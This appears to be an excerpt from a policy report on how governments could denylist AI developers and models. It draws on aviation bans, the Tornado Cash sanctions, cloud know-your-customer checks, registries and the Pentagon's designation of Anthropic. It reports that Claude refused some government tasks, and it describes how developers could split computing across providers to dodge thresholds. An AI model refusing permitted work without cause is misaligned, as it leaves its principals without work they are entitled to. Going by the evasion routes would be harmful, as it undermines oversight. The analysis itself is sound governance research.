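Many entries cover every airline that a particular country's authorities have certified, sometimes with named exceptions, because inspectors cannot rely on a certificate from an authority that does not do its job. This is harsh on good airlines, but the exceptions let an airline show that it is safer than its regulator's record suggests. The country certificates in Trager and colleagues' scheme had no such exceptions.

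Two features of aviation make this easier than it would be for AI. Countries already share minimum safety standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention, so the Commission can judge a foreign airline by rules that its own government has accepted. A banned plane also has to land at an airport, where staff can turn it away, but a customer in Paris can use a model hosted in another country without any border check. Even with these advantages, the EU supplements its denylist with an allowlist. Under rules from 2014, foreign airlines need a safety authorisation before they fly commercially to the EU.

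### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

All of these lists name somebody who could, in principle, change their behaviour, but in 2022 OFAC listed software that its own creators could no longer change.

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer" that runs on the Ethereum network. Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's account address can follow the money. To prevent this, a user deposits a fixed sum, say 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), in a common pool, receives a secret key, and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can hardly tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the network, process the deposits and withdrawals automatically.

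The developers could originally update the programs that ran the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, at least 20 of the programs could never be altered or removed by anyone.

U.S. Treasury (2022) announced the listing on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. The legal ground was material support for harmful cyber activity. OFAC listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, then replaced the listing that November with a broader one that also relied on sanctions against North Korea. People could still study the code, but Americans could not put money through the mixer. Those with money already in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

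Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. The trial court sided with the Treasury, comparing the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision.

Willett, writing for the court, explains that the 1977 Act lets OFAC block "property", which means something that can be owned. An owner can normally keep others away from what they own, but nobody could do that with the unchangeable programs. The vending machine comparison failed for the same reason, since a vending machine's owner can unplug it. The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which OFAC's regulations count as property. The court answered that a contract needs another party, and here there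 was only code. It considered the programs tools for providing a service, and running them took no human effort.

Willett also noted that the listing had not stopped the software. The pools still worked for anyone with an internet connection, including the North Korean hackers. The court accepted that this left a gap in the law and said that filling it was up to Congress.

The ruling was fairly narrow. It concerned the unchangeable programs, which the court distinguished from others that the developers could still disconnect. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list. The Treasury still removed the whole entry on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe. Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list. Another, Roman Storm, stood trial on charges that included conspiring to violate the sanctions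 by continuing to operate the mixer. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the jury could not agree on that charge but convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial.

As with the pools, the developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back. But each pool program is a single program on a shared network that nobody can switch off, while an open-weight model exists as many separate copies. Nobody controls all the copies, but the operator of each computer running one can delete it, which matters for enforcement.

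So a government could still give orders to the people who host and run the copies, but the 1977 Act may be the wrong law for this. If an American hospital downloads a free foreign model and runs it on its own machines, the hospital plainly has property, but it is less clear that any foreigner has an interest in it. The developer might keep one through copyright or the licence terms. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning does not settle the point, and it covers only this Act and the North Korea sanctions law that relies on it. A law written for AI could avoid the question by forbidding people to host or use a listed model, whoever owns it.

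Such a law would still have to identify the model. OFAC could list the pools by their network addresses, which never change. A model file has a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but even slight retraining changes it. A list of fingerprints would therefore catch exact copies but miss almost every derivative model.

Strict liability would also be harder to justify than it is for banks. Willett pointed out that anyone could send a person money through Tornado Cash without asking, and so expose the recipient to a penalty. A business could be similarly exposed if it bought ordinary software without knowing that the supplier had built it on a listed model. A fair rule would probably penalise the business only once it knew, or should have known, about the model.

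## How would a denylist of AI developers and deployers work?

An AI denylist could rely on private businesses for most of its enforcement, much as financial sanctions do. In Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flowchart of national rules for advanced civilian models starts with such a list. If a developer that wants to train a new large model is on a "SANCTIONS list", its cloud provider blocks it. Otherwise, the developer moves on to a risk assessment. Someone would still have to decide who belongs on the list, for what conduct, and what everyone else must do about them.

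### Whom or what to list

The most obvious party to put on a denylist is the developer, which has a legal identity, an address for official letters and often a cloud account that somebody can close. The drawback is that the listing would cover all of the developer's work. If Larkfield falsified the tests of its referral-letter model, listing the company would also stop work on its harmless appointment reminders.

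A company can also dissolve and start again under the same managers with new investors, which an ownership rule like OFAC's would miss. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that cloud providers record a customer's directors, senior managers and "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. An authority could use those records to list individuals and trace the people who hid the test results to their next company. Being listed is a severe penalty for a junior engineer, so it ought to require proof of personal fault.

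Listing a model by name does not affect the developer's other products, and it suits cases where a model is dangerous but nobody is at fault. However, one name may cover many models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. They would let developers register a family together and submit a full new registration only when a new version exceeds the best earlier one by, for example, 20% in size, training computation or data. A denylist could use the same families if each entry stated whether it covered one version or all of them.

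Sometimes the deployer is at fault. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) treats a deployment as a combination of a model, its data, the actions it can take, its human supervision, its shutdown controls and its intended use, and proposes that regulators approve or refuse each combination. If one of Larkfield's 400 hospitals dismissed the nurse who checked the model's work, the regulator could act against only that hospital. But the regulator could have to make 400 separate decisions about one model, and few suppliers could keep track of them.

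### What counts as a listable breach

A capability threshold would be the easiest ground to apply and probably the least fair. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers register any model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or 10²³ if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological weapons. Crossing such a threshold shows that a model is large or specialised, not that its developer did anything wrong. A developer would commit a breach by failing to register or by registering with false information. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, the Carnegie Endowment proposal, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) would punish deceptive disclosures with at least de-registration. They would also outlaw the use of unregistered models, so a de-registered model could no longer be used legally.

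Ignoring an official order is a much better ground for listing a company. The authority has already told the company what to do and by when, so it only has to prove that the company did not do it. But many national AI bodies lack the power to give such orders. The company also needs a chance to appeal against the order, or it will be wrongly listed when the order is mistaken.

Concealing a serious incident should also be grounds for listing, because regulators still rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them. But managers who could face exclusion for knowing about an incident may prefer not to investigate. The rule could reduce this risk by requiring proof of deliberate concealment and treating prompt reports leniently, even embarrassing ones.

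Repeated lesser breaches matter when a company treats fines as a running cost. But a developer with fifty products will probably miss more filing deadlines than a developer with one, even if the larger developer is more careful, so simply counting breaches would penalise it for its size. It would be better to issue a final warning after, say, three similar breaches in two years. If the company then broke the rule again, it would have ignored an order, which is less excusable and also easier to prove.

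### What an entry must contain

An employee at a cloud company who has never heard of Larkfield should be able to act on the entry without telephoning anyone. It might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Legal name and aliases | Larkfield Ltd, trading as Larkfield Health |
| Company number | 0482913 |
| Affiliates | Larkfield Cloud Ltd |
| Models | Referral Sorter, versions 3.0 to 3.4, with a registry number for each |
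| File hashes | One for each file of weights |
| Reasons | Submitted false results for a required safety test; link to the full decision |
| Scope | No computing power for training; no new public contracts |
| Exemptions | Repairs and support for hospitals that signed before the listing |
| Dates | Listed 1 March 2027; expires 1 March 2029 unless the authority renews it |

The hashes are digital fingerprints, so they match only exact copies. The reasons matter more here than on OFAC's list, because foreign regulators would want to check whether Larkfield's conduct also broke their own rules before they copied the entry. Some reasons should stay partly secret. For example, if a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, the entry can include that fact but leave out the prompt that produces the instructions.

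An expiry date on a listing forces the authority to review the case. It also lets an offender wait out the listing, so the authority needs the option to renew it.

Intermediaries also need to know that they are reading the current version. Saparning would publish every revocation of a permit in a "transparency log", a public record designed to let anyone detect later changes. Browsers already rely on similar logs to check the certificates that identify websites. Each permit would also carry a hash of the evidence behind the decision, so the authority could not secretly revise its reasons after a complaint.

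A mismatched hash shows that somebody changed a document after filing it. If Larkfield invented its test results before submitting them, the hash of the false report would still match, so Saparning overstates what this system can do when he says that a mismatched hash exposes fake audits.

### What each intermediary would have to refuse

An authority could impose duties on some intermediaries and not others.

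| Intermediary | What it would refuse | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power to train or run models | Some developers own their data centres |
| Chip seller | New chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Model-hosting site | Accounts and listed files | People can upload altered copies |
| App store | Apps from the company or built on its model | The store may not know which model an app uses |
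| Bank | Payments | Wages, refunds and repairs stop too |
| Government buyer | Public contracts | Private customers can still buy |

Cloud providers are the most useful of these for restricting large-scale training. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend access to a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip after exporting it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that the same duties should cover technology companies that use their own data centres, or a large developer could avoid the checks by calling its training internal. These companies have no separate provider to check them, so the authority would have to inspect them directly.

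Heim and colleagues also found that cloud providers can block a customer much more easily than a model. Providers routinely close accounts, but as of 2024 they could not recognise a particular model on their machines without looking at the customer's code or data. Some sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from looking. Model-hosting sites can recognise models more easily because they hold the files and can compare hashes. It therefore makes sense to send cloud providers mainly the names of companies and hosting sites mainly the names of models.

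Banks should probably be the last to enforce a denylist. Cutting off a company's payments is powerful, but it affects everything the company does, including paying the engineers who repair the dangerous model.

### How cloud providers would check their customers

Banks call the process of establishing who a customer is and what they are doing "know your customer". In Egan and Heim's version for cloud computing, a provider would do roughly the following for customers that want very large amounts of computing power:

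1. Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, address and tax number, and the identities of its managers and owners.
2. Check these details against government registers and sanctions lists.
3. Ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would only run a model but appears to be training one.
5. Report high-risk customers to the government and refuse those that the rules exclude.

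*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to deny computing power above a threshold to anyone they have not verified.

Providers can measure a customer's total computation without reading anyone's data, because they bill by the chip-hour. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At that rate, a customer would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 69 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to running 30,000 chips for 96 days, which would give the provider plenty of time to notice.

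But if the customer divided the work equally among four providers, each would see only a quarter of the total. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers similarly split their money into smaller deposits, until the law made this a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers share information to catch such splitting, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. A threshold also lets a listed developer rent small amounts without a full check, so a denylist would require providers to run at least a quick name search on every business customer.

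Compliance could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022 to comply with rules against financial crime. They expect the AI scheme to cost far less, since it would affect only a few providers and their largest customers. The scheme would still need real penalties. US banks largely neglected their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

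A new US rule is the closest practical trial of these duties, though it targets companies for where they are based, not for breaking a safety rule. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in nearby countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls US exports, restricted these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips.

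This limit applies to the computing capacity a customer has at any one time, while the 10²⁶ threshold applies to the total computation used. A capacity limit applies from the day a customer rents the chips. A customer with 700 chips could stay below the limit indefinitely, but would need about eleven years to reach 10²⁶ operations at the speed assumed above.

The rule also requires chip suppliers to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. An AI denylist could copy this requirement, because an offender may rent computing power through a small reseller that isn't on the list.

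Its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A law creating an AI denylist should explicitly cover services as well as goods.

### Registries and revocable permits

A registry would give the denylist reliable names. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring developers to register qualifying models before releasing them to the public, and to update the entries twice a year. Each model would have a unique identifier in a database that anyone could search, but most technical information would stay confidential. Each entry would include the model's status, which could be "recalled".

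They would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products would face a fine, so it would demand proof of registration before signing a contract. They do not think it worth prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot. They would also give businesses 6 to 12 months to learn the rules before the duty took effect.

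The duty applies only to models above the registry's thresholds, but a hospital cannot tell how much computation went into a model that somebody else trained. It would have to rely on the developer's guarantee, and an authority should not fine the hospital if that guarantee turned out to be false.

Registering a model also does not mean approving it. McKernon and colleagues leave out licences and mandatory safety standards because they consider the tests too immature to support them. A dangerous model with complete paperwork could therefore stay on the registry until somebody used another power to remove it.

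Saparning instead proposes requiring permission, in the form of a certificate that states what a system may do, under what conditions and until when. The certificate would depend on the system's scores for risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In safety-critical uses a system would have to pass all five, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. Regulators could revoke the certificate if there was a serious incident, the evidence proved false, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or they raised the standard.

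Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems. This is plausible for hospitals, which can hardly operate without insurance, but less plausible for a small company that never had any. He also describes certification as a "strategic moat" that would bring economic rents to whoever controls it. That is a good reason not to let a private company issue the certificates, because it would profit from them and be very hard to replace.

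### Denylist or allowlist?

A system of revocable permits is an allowlist, and it fails in different circumstances from a denylist.

| What goes wrong | Under a denylist | Under an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator is slow to examine a newcomer | The newcomer trades, safe or not | The newcomer waits, safe or not |
| The regulator is slow to act against an offender | The offender keeps trading | The offender keeps trading until its permit expires |
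| The offender changes its name | It trades until somebody makes the connection | It cannot trade until it gets a new permit |
| The regulator loses its staff | Old entries remain, but new offenders escape | Permits run out and careful companies have to stop |

A denylist is clearly more vulnerable than an allowlist to an offender changing its name. An offender could still get around an allowlist by buying a company that already has a permit, but that is slower and more expensive than registering a new name. Permits would need to lapse, or at least be reviewed, when a company changes hands.

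A slow regulator harms the public more under a denylist and honest companies more under an allowlist. For example, the new BIS rule contains an allowlist for designers of advanced chips, which could harm companies that have done nothing wrong. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in some countries, including Israel, will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

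The best arrangement is probably to require permits for the largest training runs and for dangerous uses of AI, and to use a denylist for all other deployers. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator could examine each company without creating a long queue, and a mistake there could be very serious. Deployers are far too numerous to examine individually, and most use AI for ordinary purposes.

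### Graduated listings and exemptions

Listings could vary in severity. Heim and colleagues describe measures short of a full cutoff that a cloud provider could take, such as stopping one suspicious task, slowing access or reducing computing power. The lowest grade of listing might require only closer monitoring. A middle grade could forbid new training but let existing models keep running, and the highest would forbid all dealings outside the exemptions.

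Intermediaries may not respect these distinctions. A cloud provider as cautious as the banks might drop any customer whose name appears on the list. Each entry should therefore state what remains lawful, and the law should protect a business that relies on that statement in good faith.

Some exemptions would be necessary from the first day:

- **Safety research.** Independent researchers may need the listed model to find out what is wrong with it. They could get access on secured computers, with a ban on passing the model on. An exemption for the listed developer's own research is riskier, because it could describe almost any training as safety work. An outside body should approve each project.
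- **Hospitals and other essential services.** These should be able to keep using a model that still works safely, and to receive repairs. If the model itself is dangerous, the regulator needs a recall and a replacement, not an exemption. The authority should limit the exemption to contracts signed before the listing, or the offender could recruit more hospitals to make itself harder to punish.
- **Existing users.** Other customers need time to move their data and find a new supplier. The November rule gives data centres that already serve restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS allowed slightly less in September 2025, when it extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And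 Compliance Implications* (2025) describes a temporary licence for limited dealings with some of those companies, which ran out after about two months.

A long transition also gives the offender time to move its weights and staff elsewhere. The authority could limit this by stopping new training immediately and giving extra time only to customers.

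## Which AI developers have governments already listed, and with what result?

The US government has already put AI developers on lists that restrict who may deal with them. Most of these developers are Chinese, but in March 2026 it also listed Anthropic, a leading US AI company. None of these listings was for breaking an AI safety rule, but they are evidence of how officials use such powers and how customers react.

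### Chinese developers on the Entity List

BIS, the bureau behind the November rule on renting AI chips, also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations. Nobody may send these organisations American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules without a licence. The restriction also applies abroad, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to resell an American chip to a listed company. It is narrower than an OFAC listing because it does not freeze money and Americans may still buy from the organisation.

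A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations to add. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can therefore list a developer for what that developer might do, and it does not have to hear from the developer first. It adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

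In October 2019 BIS listed several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, over the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute that BIS said developed advanced AI for users close to China's military. The academy said the decision had no factual basis.

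Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, has done well since, and sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. As a Chinese company, it was already barred from buying the best American chips, so the government listing probably hurt it less than it would hurt a developer elsewhere.

The Wire China reported that listing the academy would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. In March 2024 the academy had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed on red lines for AI. The listing does not forbid talking to the academy or reading its published research, but it makes joint work on unpublished models harder, because sending the academy technical material can require a licence.

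People may also be more cautious than the law requires. After BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, the IEEE, an international engineering association, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department explained that the listing did not require one. A safety denylist could easily have the same effect on researchers.

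### Lists based on nationality, and naming offenders in Japan

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would create a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Federal agencies could not use AI on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The list would be based on the developer's country, so it would include AI from careful and careless Chinese developers alike.

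Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is closer to a register of offenders than to a denylist. It sets no fines, but it lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then provide guidance, advice and information. According to press coverage of the bill, this could include naming malicious businesses, although the act does not expressly provide for it.

### How Anthropic came to be on a list

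American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

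In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns understandable at a meeting on 24 February 2026. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over his department.

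Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

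The paperwork began on 2 March, the next working day, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

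The government had by then taken four separate measures, with different results in court.

| Measure | What it barred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | The California court blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | The California court set it aside |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | The California court set it aside |
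| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by 2 to 1 |

Hegseth's post came closest to a full denylist. Read literally, it barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

Customers reacted before the courts ruled. Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours or days, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in force. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first three on 26 March, so that estimate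 was never tested.

### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252, the legal basis for one of the two designations, deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had insisted openly on contract terms, and she found no reason to think it would turn to sabotage.

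The Pentagon's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company could do neither. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. After that, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. The government stopped relying on the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

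The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which the memo linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and so violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years and first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

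She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The company had no notice of the case against it and no chance to respond before the ban, although it could have quickly corrected the mistake about how its technology works. Officials had not shown that the matter was too urgent to allow for notice and a response. Lin relied partly on a decision made nine days earlier by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first giving it a proper chance to respond. The court sent the listing back to the Pentagon but left it in force because it had found only procedural errors.

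Section 3252 has its own safeguards, and Lin found that Hegseth had not followed them. He had to determine that no milder measure would be enough and explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but in his letters he stated only that none would be enough. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

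Judge Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and accepted that it could choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Her court granted a permanent injunction, and The National Law Review has since reported no further action in that case.

### The ruling in Washington

The other designation rested on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under that act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so the court was not hearing an appeal of Lin's ruling. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court accepted Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm,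 but weighed that against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The decision relied largely on the act's wording. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and does not mention an adversary. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In their view the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

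The majority found the Pentagon's practical worry reasonable. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's example of a "critical defense system" that might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, objects that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

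The court also rejected Anthropic's other arguments, which The National Law Review summarises:

- **Milder measures.** The Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of slowly examining each system that used Claude. Ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much.
- **Due process.** A chance to object after the ban was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute.
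- **Free speech.** The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It had not retaliated during the company's earlier years of campaigning for AI safety.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's broader point that the president and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". This is the most persuasive part of the government's case, because voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in war but not a software supplier. Anthropic answers that it never tried to run military operations. It declined to sell its product for two uses it considered unsafe, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

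Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes her view that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would force a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith to either accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

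The ruling could reach well beyond AI developers. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off nonpaying customers could count as a supply chain risk, since it could "deny" the government access. If Larkfield sold its referral software to military hospitals with the right to cut them off for nonpayment, the Pentagon could exclude the company without finding any wrongdoing.

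### Where the two courts disagree

Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is fair with respect to the definitions, because a person can manipulate a product without being an adversary. The official had listed the company under both laws on the same day for the same conduct, and a few words in those definitions explain why he won under one law and lost under the other.

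The rulings are hard to reconcile on the reasons for the listing. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company had criticised it. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, while the majority took it to mean that they were not punishing speech. The rulings also differ on whether the listing was urgent. Lin found that it was not, and thought the company should have had a hearing first.

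Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms on the military's version of Claude, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both statements can be true at different times, because Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered but could train the next one to refuse more tasks. The Pentagon would probably catch an obvious refusal in testing before it installed that model, though no set of tests covers every situation in a war.

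### What has happened since

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such requests seldom succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

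Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors have to keep Claude out of work they do "as part of the performance of" a covered contract. It is unclear whether this includes a Claude-based accounting tool that a contractor uses for all its business. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. The surviving designation may therefore bring back, in practice, part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

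The designation has not cut Anthropic off from the US government. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using its Mythos model in the spring, while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael said on television that it was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic's terms of service as the reason and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain work. Lin had blocked the widest measures within a month, so the company's success does not prove that such a listing is harmless. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might not have survived until the first ruling.

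The Pentagon listed a company for keeping restrictions that the company regarded as safety measures, not for breaking a safety rule. It also does not seem to have treated all such restrictions alike. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may differ in who interprets the limits and how, which could explain the different treatment. However, the companies' public statements do not make clear what a supplier would have to do to stay off the list.

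## How do product recalls work, and how much do they recover?

A company that recalls a car or a cot has to find thousands of strangers and persuade them to do something inconvenient, whereas the Pentagon was instructing its own staff when it ordered Claude removed from its systems. Companies often fail at this, even when a regulator backs the recall and the repair is free.

### From a defect to a repair

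Recalls differ between products and countries, but most go through similar steps:

1. Somebody notices a defect, usually through complaints, injuries, warranty claims or tests.
2. The company reports it to a regulator.
3. The regulator or the company judges how serious the hazard is.
4. The company agrees to a recall, or the regulator orders one.
5. The company stops sales and tells owners.
6. It repairs or replaces the product, or takes it back and refunds the price.
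7. It reports how many units it has dealt with, and the regulator checks its progress.

Early detection matters most for products that go on sale without official approval, such as cars in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before companies build them. The agency can, however, order or encourage a recall afterwards.

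The main recall systems differ in how quickly a company must report and who can force it to act. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household goods, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medicines and medical devices.

| Products | When the company must report | Hazard classes | Who can order a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer goods | Within 24 hours of learning of a possible substantial hazard | A (worst) to C | The CPSC, after a hearing |
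| US vehicles | Within five working days of deciding that there is a safety defect | None | NHTSA |
| US medical devices | Within 10 working days of starting a repair or removal to reduce a health risk | I (worst) to III | The FDA |
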